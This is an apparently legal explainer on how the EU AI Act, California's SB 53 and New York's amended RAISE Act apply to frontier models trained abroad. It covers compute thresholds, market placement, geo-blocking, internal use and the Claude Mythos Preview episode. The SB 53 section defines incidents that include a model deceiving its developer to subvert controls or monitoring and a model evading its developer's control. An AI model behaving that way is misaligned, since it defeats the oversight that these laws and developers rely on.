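# Do Frontier AI Laws in the EU, California and New York Reach Models Trained Abroad and Never Marketed There?

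## What do the three laws regulate, and when do they apply?

The European Union, California and New York have each enacted rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. The EU's rules form one chapter of the AI Act, a broad regulation of June 2024. California's are in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), and New York's are in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). All three require the largest developers to assess how a model could cause large-scale harm, act on what they find and report serious incidents to the authorities.

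Suppose a company outside the EU, California and New York trains a very large model on computers in its home country. Its own engineers use the model every day. The company may have customers at home, but it sells access to nobody in those three places. Whether it has any duties under these laws depends on what triggers each duty, and the triggers vary between the laws and even between neighbouring paragraphs of the same law.

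A duty has a training trigger if it arises when someone trains, or begins to train, a model, whether or not anyone else can ever use it. It has a release trigger if it arises only when the developer makes the model available to people outside the company. A law may also require a territorial link, meaning some connection with the place, such as a customer, server, employee or sale. A developer can put off a release-triggered duty by not releasing the model, but this does not put off a training-triggered duty. If the developer has trained a large enough model, its main way to avoid a training-triggered duty is to show that the territorial link is missing.

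### The EU AI Act

The relevant chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The duties fall on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or brand, whether or not users pay. A provider may be located inside or outside the Union. Because the definition joins development and placing on the market with "and", a company that has only developed a model does not yet meet it.

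The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these terms. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. (An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step by a computer; the laws use the total number to measure the computing power used in training.) A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech, or only play chess, does not qualify.

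Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must prove that its model, exceptionally, does not match the most advanced ones. In the Commission's view, good safeguards do not take a model out of the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

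Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to downstream companies (businesses that build the model into their own products), adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there. Releasing a model as open source can exempt its provider from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not if it is a systemic-risk model. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

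Only the Commission enforces this chapter, through its AI Office. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious predecessor to SB 53 that addressed catastrophic harms from the largest models, and convened experts to recommend an alternative. SB 53 carries out their recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis described it as "very light-touch" and reliant mainly on transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* counts it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI.

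California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) uses three nested definitions. A frontier model is a general model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year; the statute does not specify where the revenue must come from. None of the three definitions refers to a market or a customer, which is the most fundamental difference from the EU's "provider".

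Many of the duties refer to catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

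All frontier developers must publish a transparency report, including the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not silence or punish employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act.

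Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

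Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. They must add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also give the covered employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

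Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty. The employee protections are separate provisions in the Labor Code, and an employee who wins in court under them can recover attorney's fees.

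### New York's RAISE Act

Anything written about the New York law before 27 March 2026 may be out of date, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed a new version that day. She had signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the legislature dropped the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the yearly independent audit and the protections for whistleblowers. It also replaced a test based on how much a developer had spent on computing with California's revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million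 instead of $30 million.

New York's amended RAISE Act is close to a copy of California's SB 53. Its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's in substance, as do its requirements for a framework, a transparency report and quarterly summaries on internal use. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks and reports identical.

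New York's law differs from California's SB 53 in several ways. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, while California allows 15 days. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement about its ownership, offices and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The law exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research. An express territorial clause limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". SB 53 has no such clause. Cooley notes that California courts generally apply a presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that a statute covers only conduct inside the state unless the legislature indicated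 otherwise. Morrison Foerster, also considering the lack of a territorial clause, concludes that SB 53 may apply outside the state.

A new office inside the Department of Financial Services administers the Act and can write further rules under it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only from large frontier developers. The office can impose $1,000 for each day without a valid disclosure statement, plus the unpaid contributions. (The clause on daily penalties uses the term "large frontier model", which the New York State Senate text does not define.) A developer that ignored the filing duty for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. The EU ceiling for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, which gives a foreign developer more reason to take an uncertain claim of EU jurisdiction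 seriously.

### How the laws count computing power

The states' training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside both state laws. The threshold is also part of the state laws' definition of the models they cover, whereas exceeding the EU's threshold only creates a presumption.

The laws also count training compute differently. California and New York add the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage alone crosses the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. The European Commission gives much more detailed rules. It generally counts all computing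 that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computing used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger parent model from which the developer distils a smaller one. It accepts an estimate within 30% of the true figure. The state statutes do not mention synthetic data, so a developer near the threshold could reasonably arrive at different totals for the same model.

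These thresholds may change. The Commission can adjust the EU figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them.

### One model, from training to sale

The company from the opening example now plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the wording of both state statutes, it qualifies as a frontier developer on the day the run starts, because it has initiated the training of a model and intends to use enough computing power to make it a frontier model. If its revenue is high enough, it is also a large frontier developer. In the EU, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning when the large pre-training run starts, which is the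 main run that builds the model's general abilities. The Commission wants providers to estimate their computing needs before that point so that they can notify in time. But it addresses this to providers, and the company has not placed anything on the EU market.

After training a model, a developer may use it internally, without giving any outsider access to it. In California and New York, a large frontier developer's framework and quarterly summaries must cover internal use, so those duties apply before any release. In the EU, the difficulty is whether internal use can ever count as placing a model on the market. The Commission thinks that in some cases it can.

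Next the company lets an outside laboratory test the model for dangerous capabilities. This does not count as deployment under the state laws. They define deploying a frontier model as letting a third party use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software, but they exclude access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The company deploys the model when it sells access to its first customer in its home country, because the definition of deployment does not say where the third party must be. Taken literally, the definition makes the transparency report due at that point. It does not settle whether California or New York can require a report for a sale between two foreign companies, which is a question of territorial reach.

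Placing on the market is narrower. The AI Act defines this as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Supply through a download, a cloud service or an API (an interface through which a customer's software calls the model) can be enough. The company could therefore have deployed its model, in the American sense, for years at home before placing it on the EU market. It may also lose control over the timing, since a downstream company abroad can build the model into a product and bring that product to the EU.

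The laws treat later changes to a model differently. In California and New York, a developer must issue a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version. The Commission treats everything the provider itself does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same lifecycle. Throughout that lifecycle, the provider must keep its documentation up to date and, for systemic-risk models, reassess the risks.

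### Dates, amendments and federal pre-emption

The three laws take effect in stages that run from 2024 to 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the original RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
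| 27 March 2026 | Governor Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended RAISE Act takes effect |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

In October 2026, the EU chapter and SB 53 apply, but the RAISE Act does not yet. The EU duties took effect a year before enforcement began. The timeline in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that a provider that placed a new model on the market during that year had to comply from the outset, although the Commission could not yet fine it. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It is less clear how much enforcement to expect. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement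 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36.

The EU's first substantive amendment of the AI Act, a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. It does not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The National Law Review also lists new powers of inspection and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It describes them alongside this supervision of systems, so they may not all apply to a developer that supplies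 only a model.

The American statutes face a different uncertainty, because a valid federal law can pre-empt, or displace, state law on the same subject. Cooley reported in spring 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and advised developers that both statutes remained in force until Congress or the courts acted. SB 53 contains a clause under which it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. The amended RAISE Act has no such clause, but federal law can pre-empt it without one. Both statutes also provide for federal incident-reporting rules that exist alongside the states' own. State regulators may designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, and a developer that declares its intention to follow that standard then satisfies the state's reporting duty by meeting it.

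## When is a foreign model placed on the EU market?

A developer outside the EU takes on the AI Act's duties for a general-purpose model when it first supplies that model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Training the model elsewhere or having no office in Europe does not exempt the developer. It is difficult to decide when an online service available worldwide counts as supply in the EU.

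### The wording of the Act

Four provisions set this rule. Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), covers providers from third countries as well as the Union. Article 3(3) defines a provider, Article 3(9) defines placing on the market, and Article 3(10) defines the supply that placing on the market requires.

A foreign developer can therefore argue that it has not supplied the model to anyone, that it has supplied it only to customers outside the EU, or that its supply was not commercial. It cannot rely on having supplied the model for free, because Article 3(10) also covers free supply.

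None of these definitions mentions servers. A company that serves a customer in Frankfurt from a data centre in Texas is supplying the model for use on the Union market. The wording suggests that a company renting servers in Frankfurt to serve customers in Brazil is not doing so.

The compliance deadline also depends on when a model is first supplied in the EU. A model trained in 2024 but first offered in the EU in October 2026 does not get the August 2027 deadline, which covers only models already on the EU market before August 2025. The test applies to each model separately. A developer that sells an older model in the EU is the provider of that model, but those sales do not place its newer, unreleased model on the market.

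### The Commission's list of channels

In paragraph 53 of its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives examples of how a developer can place a model on the market:

- offering access through an API or a cloud computing service;
- publishing the model in a software library, or uploading it to a public repository for direct download;
- supplying a physical copy, or copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure;
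- building the model into a chatbot on a website or into a mobile app in an app store.

The list also includes some internal processes, which raise separate problems. The chatbot and app examples matter to a company that sees itself as selling a consumer product and has never offered the underlying model on its own. If it launches the app in the EU, it also places the model on the market, and the duties for models apply in addition to any for the app.

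Almost every example in the list requires the supply to take place "on the Union market". The list therefore shows which activities count as supply, but not when making a model available worldwide counts as supplying it in the EU. The European Commission refers developers to its general guidance on product law, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), and to case-by-case assessment for that question.

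Like the guidelines, the Blue Guide does not bind developers or courts. According to ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), it is key to interpreting EU product rules but applies mainly to goods that carry the CE safety mark, such as machinery, toys and medical equipment. Applying it to AI models is an analogy, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on whether the analogy is valid.

The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and markets change. On 1 May 2026, the web page where it publishes them still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date. A developer relying on the guidelines should check for a later version.

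### A website that anyone can use

Suppose the company advertises its chatbot only in its home country but lets anyone with an email address sign up, and some of its users live in Lyon and Warsaw.

For ordinary products, the Commission asks whether the seller targets people in the EU. According to the European Commission's (2024) slides on the Blue Guide, the test in the 2016 edition was whether a website aimed its offer at the Union market and had an ordering and shipping system. The 2022 edition adopts the legal presumption in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation that a product offered online is made available if the offer targets end users in the Union. Baker McKenzie's *Update of the content of the European Commission's Blue Guide* lists signs of targeting, including delivery to the EU, acceptance of payment from users there and the use of EU languages. Under a recital of the Market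 Surveillance Regulation, it is not enough that people in a member state can open the website.

This gives the company a reasonable defence, but the signs of targeting are hard to apply to a chatbot. An online shop can let people in Lyon view its website and still refuse to ship there, whereas a chatbot that answers a user in Lyon has already delivered its service. Language is weak evidence because English, French, Spanish and Portuguese are official EU languages that people also speak all over the world. Payment is stronger evidence, since a company that sets prices in euros will struggle to claim that it was not seeking European customers.

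The presumption also covers only targeted offers, which it treats as making a model available. An untargeted offer could still qualify without it. The Commission could rely on Article 3(10) alone, arguing that the company supplied its model to people in the EU in the course of its business. The company would reply that supply "on the Union market" requires some decision to enter that market. That reply is persuasive if the company has a handful of accidental users in the EU, but much less so if a tenth of its revenue comes from customers there.

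### Geo-blocking that a few users evade

The company would be safer if it refused all users in the EU. It could block internet addresses there, reject payment cards issued there and exclude the EU in its terms of service. A few people would still get through with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

The Commission's examples do not cover a company that blocks users in the EU when a few of them get around the block. If targeting is what matters, though, the company has made no offer to people in the EU. That defence is weaker if the block is only nominal, such as a box in which users declare that they live elsewhere. It is weaker still if the company can see from its billing records that many customers are in the EU and keeps charging them.

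*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, raises a different possibility, that somebody outside the EU uses a geo-blocked model to hack software systems inside it. The Act also applies in some situations where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", and CMS considers it unclear whether this would cover such a model. The developer has a good argument that it would not, because the output clause concerns AI systems, meaning the finished products, while the duties for general-purpose models fall on whoever places a model on the market. Even if the clause covered the system used in the attack, it would not make the developer a provider of the model.

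### Weights on a global repository

A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download has a much weaker argument that it has not placed the model on the EU market. The European Commission treats the first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" as placing the model on the market. Because the upload itself counts, the Commission need not find anyone in the EU who downloaded the file. The developer is the provider even if another company hosts the repository.

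A developer that uploads a model to a public repository without restriction has accepted distribution everywhere, including the EU, because such a repository exists to distribute files to anyone who wants them. This is so even though the developer could argue that a repository open to the whole world targets nobody in particular. To keep the option of staying out of the EU market, the developer would have to restrict downloads by country or exclude the EU in its licence.

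A university or a charity may have a better argument that its upload is not a commercial activity. The European Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. A non-profit body can act in such a context, depending on how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends, but occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists generally fall outside it. The Commission seems to have taken a similar view in its guidelines on AI models. When it set its compute threshold for general-purpose models, it disregarded several models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, because it thought them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services could not expect the same treatment.

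### Free previews for selected partners

Developers often give a new model to a few organisations before they release it. If one of those organisations is in the EU, this early access may already place the model on the EU market.

A supply need not be open to the public. EDANA's *The implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), trade association guidance that reproduces the Blue Guide's wording, explains that making a product available requires a written or verbal offer or agreement between two or more persons. A private preview contract fits that description. One of the Commission's examples is a model copied onto "a customer's own infrastructure", which implies that a single customer can be enough. Offering the preview for free makes no difference if the developer does so to win customers or improve its product.

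The developer's best reply is that the partner is only testing the model. Article 3(10) has no exception for evaluation, unlike the American definitions of deployment, so the developer would have to rely on the Act's separate exclusions for research and testing before market entry, or argue that a test is not "use on the Union market".

The question is harder when the partner is a multinational. The developer may sign a contract with a parent company in Seattle whose engineers in Dublin and Munich then use the preview. That is use in the EU on the natural reading of Article 3(10), but the developer could argue that it supplied the model in Seattle and its partner brought it into the EU. A contract limiting the preview to staff outside the EU would avoid the dispute.

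### Launches withheld from the EU

Companies have kept AI products out of the EU for reasons that often had little to do with the AI Act. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not offer its Apple Intelligence features to EU users that year. It blamed regulatory uncertainty under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. It brought the features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its coming Llama model, which handled images as well as text, from the EU because the European regulatory environment was unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law, in particular the use of European customers' data for training.

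If a company has not supplied a model on the EU market, it has not placed the model on that market under Article 3(9), regardless of whether it stayed away because of the AI Act, another law or a commercial decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, European authorities faced the clearest test so far of how they treat a powerful model that is not on general sale. Anthropic, a US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, but decided not to release it to the public because it feared large-scale cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Anthropic gave access to 12 US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations that it did not name. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model. Of the eight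 European national cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked about it, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market, and that a release would have brought binding obligations. Her account is consistent with the Act's text, provided nobody in the EU received the preview. Outsiders cannot easily check this because most recipients are unnamed and several of the named companies employ engineers in Europe.

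Lawyers disagreed about the legal effect of the restrictions. CMS questioned whether the EU had any authority over the model and suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing before market entry. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* presented the limited access as a way of complying with the Act, because guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends staged access and vetted users. Restricting access can reduce risk, but the Act requires a developer to reduce systemic risk only if it is already a provider. If the preview never reached the EU market, the Act did not require Anthropic's restrictions.

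The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, at first based his argument on Anthropic's signature of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that helps providers show compliance. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026) reported him telling journalists that signatories must assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". That may describe what signatories have agreed to do, but signing a voluntary code does not extend the Act's territorial scope, and the argument would not apply to a developer that has not signed.

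In May the Commission began to emphasise the enforcement powers it would gain on 2 August. Regnier promised that it would then obtain access to Mythos if needed (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen expected requests for information and, where necessary, access to models to become mandatory (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

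The Commission's enforcement powers began on that date, but this did not change who is a provider. Anthropic sells other Claude models in the EU, so the Commission can use its powers over those. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the powers as allowing the Commission to evaluate models before release. But to compel access to the preview, which Anthropic has never supplied in the EU, the Commission would need to show that the model was on the market after all, or persuade a court that its powers reach further than the definitions suggest.

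The EU eventually negotiated access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, and talks over its scope went on for months. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that a US government export order had cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version, and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic (*Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, Business Standard, 2026). ENISA did not receive the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

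Giving a model to a public agency for security testing probably does not place it on the market, because the agency is examining the model and is not an ordinary customer. But the Act does not settle this, so a cautious developer would limit the agreement to testing.

### Appointing a representative before entry

Before a non-EU developer places a model on the EU market, Article 54 requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the Union by written mandate, unless the open-source exemption applies.

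The representative gives the authorities someone in the EU to deal with. It must check that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties as a provider, and keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model enters the market. It must cooperate with the AI Office and give it information on request. The mandate must allow the authorities to deal with the representative in addition to the developer or in its place. If the representative has reason to believe the developer is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately inform the AI Office.

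A developer that never enters the EU market does not need a representative. If it wrongly believes it has stayed out and appoints no one, it is in breach from the first day of supply, because the appointment was due before then. A developer unsure whether its website targets Europeans, or whether a partner will use a preview in Munich, could appoint a representative as a precaution. The appointment would not itself place the model on the market, because it does not supply the model to anyone.

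## Does the EU Act cover a foreign model used only inside its developer?

On an ordinary reading of Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a developer that uses a model only inside the company has not supplied it on the EU market, because it has no customer for it, and so is not its provider. But under recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, some internal use does count as placing a model on the market. Even so, the Act very probably does not cover a model whose developer has no staff, servers or customers in the EU. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model whose developer has an office in Dublin or Paris.

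Internal use can last for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It also cites an estimate by METR, which measures what AI models can do, that the most advanced internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. Developers use such models for ordinary office work and to help build their successors.

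### Four sentences in recital 97

The recital distinguishes a model from an AI system. A model becomes a system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Four sentences then deal with the duties of a model's provider:

- The duties apply once the provider has placed the model on the market.
- If the provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market.
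- The duties do not apply if the provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.
- Systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation".

Internal use can count because of the recital's sentence about building a model into a system. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". If a developer builds a coding assistant on its newest model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin, it has arguably put the assistant into service there. Under the recital, it has then placed the underlying model on the market, even though no outsider has used it.

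The exemption for purely internal processes covers much of this use, but only if the use meets both conditions. An assistant that summarises the engineers' meetings would normally qualify. A model that drafts the answer to every customer query would not, even if the customers never learn that it exists, because the company could not provide the service without it. A model that ranks job applicants would not qualify either, even if it has nothing to do with the company's products, because it affects the applicants' rights.

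Many uses are harder to classify. A developer might use an unreleased model to write training data for a cheaper model that it sells. The unreleased model has contributed to the product, but it is hard to say whether it was essential, because the Act does not define "essential" and the developer could perhaps have found similar data elsewhere.

The sentence on systemic-risk models could mean only that a developer cannot use the internal-process exemption for such a model, or it could mean that the duties apply whether or not anyone has placed the model on the market. The word "relevant" favours the first reading, because the rest of the Act determines which obligations are relevant, and it imposes them on providers.

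### How the Commission interprets the recital

The European Commission's *General FAQ*, which predates its guidelines, follows the modest reading. It treats the exemption as having three conditions: the internal process is not essential to a product or service for third parties, the process does not affect people's rights, and the model is not a systemic-risk model.

This makes the exemption almost useless to the largest developers. Their newest models will generally exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations, so they could not use the exemption even for an assistant that only summarises meetings. Putting that assistant into service in Dublin would count as placing its model on the market.

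The European Commission's guidelines (2025) recast the exemption as an example of placing a model on the market. Under the last item in their list of examples, a developer places a model on the market if it uses the model internally in a way that is essential to something it supplies to third parties, or that affects people's rights in the Union. The example does not mention systemic risk.

The Commission's example goes further than the recital. The recital sets out when the duties do not apply, but that does not mean every other internal use places a model on the market. The exemption also comes straight after a sentence about systems that the developer has put into service or made available on the market, while the Commission's example does not require the developer to have done either.

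The example also does not say where the third parties must be. Taken literally, it would mean that a developer in Texas that used an internal model to serve customers in Brazil had placed that model on the EU market. The Commission can hardly have meant this, because it also states that its examples should be interpreted in line with Articles 3(9) and 3(10), which require supply on the Union market. The sensible reading is that the product or service must go to someone in the EU.

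The part about people's rights could apply to a developer with no staff, servers or customers in the EU. Suppose people in Lyon apply for jobs at the developer's head office abroad, and it uses its internal model to reject some of them. It has arguably affected the rights of people in the EU, and so, on the literal wording of the Commission's example, placed the model on the EU market.

That result is very hard to reconcile with the articles. The company has made a decision about the applicants, but it has not supplied the model to them or to anyone else for use in the EU. A court would probably require more than such a decision. A cautious developer could avoid the argument by having people review applications from the EU without using the model.

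### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

Pistillo first made his arguments in a memorandum for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo's summary of the memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), calls the Act's application to internal use an open question and contrasts the Act with SB 53, which explicitly mentions internal use. Pistillo also treats the question as open, but he finds several ways the Act could apply.

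#### Putting a system into service

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever the provider is located. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use, and the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between systems for outsiders and systems for staff. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover a foreign developer that makes an internal system available to employees in its EU offices.

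This is his strongest textual argument, because the words "own use" appear in an article and not just in a recital. But it supports applying only the rules for AI systems. The European Commission explains that those rules depend on how someone uses the system, while the duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of use. Few of the rules for systems would apply to a coding assistant. The duties to assess systemic risk and report serious incidents would apply only if the developer had also placed the underlying model on the market.

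A developer with no staff, servers or customers in the EU is not using its system "in the Union" in any ordinary sense, so this argument fails against it. The case is harder if the developer has only servers there, and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". A company might have all its engineers in Texas but run the model in a rented data centre in Frankfurt. If the engineers type instructions and read the answers in Texas, it is natural to say that they use the system there. But if the system runs autonomously for days, the Commission could argue that it is used where the computers are.

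#### Treating internal use as supply on the market

Articles 3(9) and 3(10) require supply for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo argues that this need not involve a sale. He cites the Blue Guide's broad notion of a business-related context and Regulation 2023/1115, the EU's deforestation law, which defines the phrase to include use in the operator's or trader's own business. If the AI Act followed that definition, a developer that gave a model to its own staff in the EU could be placing it on the market. He also cites the Commission's example of internal processes.

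The comparison with the deforestation law also weakens his argument. In that law, the legislature wrote a definition that includes use in a company's own business. It put no such definition in the AI Act, which mentions own use only for AI systems.

The Blue Guide also helps him less than its phrase about business suggests. It requires an offer or agreement between at least two parties, and a developer using its own model has no second party unless a separate subsidiary employs the European staff. The guide also lists products made for the manufacturer's own use among those not placed on the market, though it notes that some EU laws expressly cover own use. The AI Act does so for systems but, on its wording, not for models.

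Pistillo himself has doubts about this argument. It departs from the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and would remove most of the difference between that phrase and "putting into service". He also points out that Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union", while Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market". The difference suggests that the drafters intended being on the market to require more than use in a European office.

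However broadly a court reads "commercial activity", it must still find that the model was supplied for distribution or use on the Union market. A developer that has no European presence and uses its model only internally has not supplied it to anyone there, including its own employees.

#### Employees in the EU as deployers

Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, regardless of where the developer built the AI system. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal and non-professional activity, which is quite different from what "deploy" means in SB 53. Pistillo suggests that an EU-based engineer who uses a coding agent developed overseas could qualify as a deployer.

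The employer may be a more natural deployer than the engineer, because the engineer works under the company's authority. Either way, the argument fails if the developer has no staff in the EU. The developer could easily lose that defence, for example if one engineer moved to Lisbon and kept using the internal assistant from home.

The duties on general-purpose models fall on providers, so being a deployer does not by itself make the company responsible for them. The engineer in Lisbon matters more because her work helps show that the company has put its system into service for its own use in the Union. The Commission could combine that fact with recital 97 to argue that the company has placed the model on the market. A developer that wants to stay clearly outside the Act would therefore block anyone in the EU, including travelling employees, from accessing its internal models.

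Pistillo also relies on the output clause in Article 2(1)(c), which could apply when a developer sends its internal system's research results to staff in Munich. But the clause does not cover models, and it would not apply this way to a developer with no staff in Europe.

#### Building the model into an internal system

Pistillo's most important argument for the largest developers rests on recital 97 and how they use their models. To have a model write and test software, a developer must connect it to an interface, the company's code, computing power and other tools, which makes it part of an AI system. Under the recital, the model counts as placed on the market when the developer puts that system into service.

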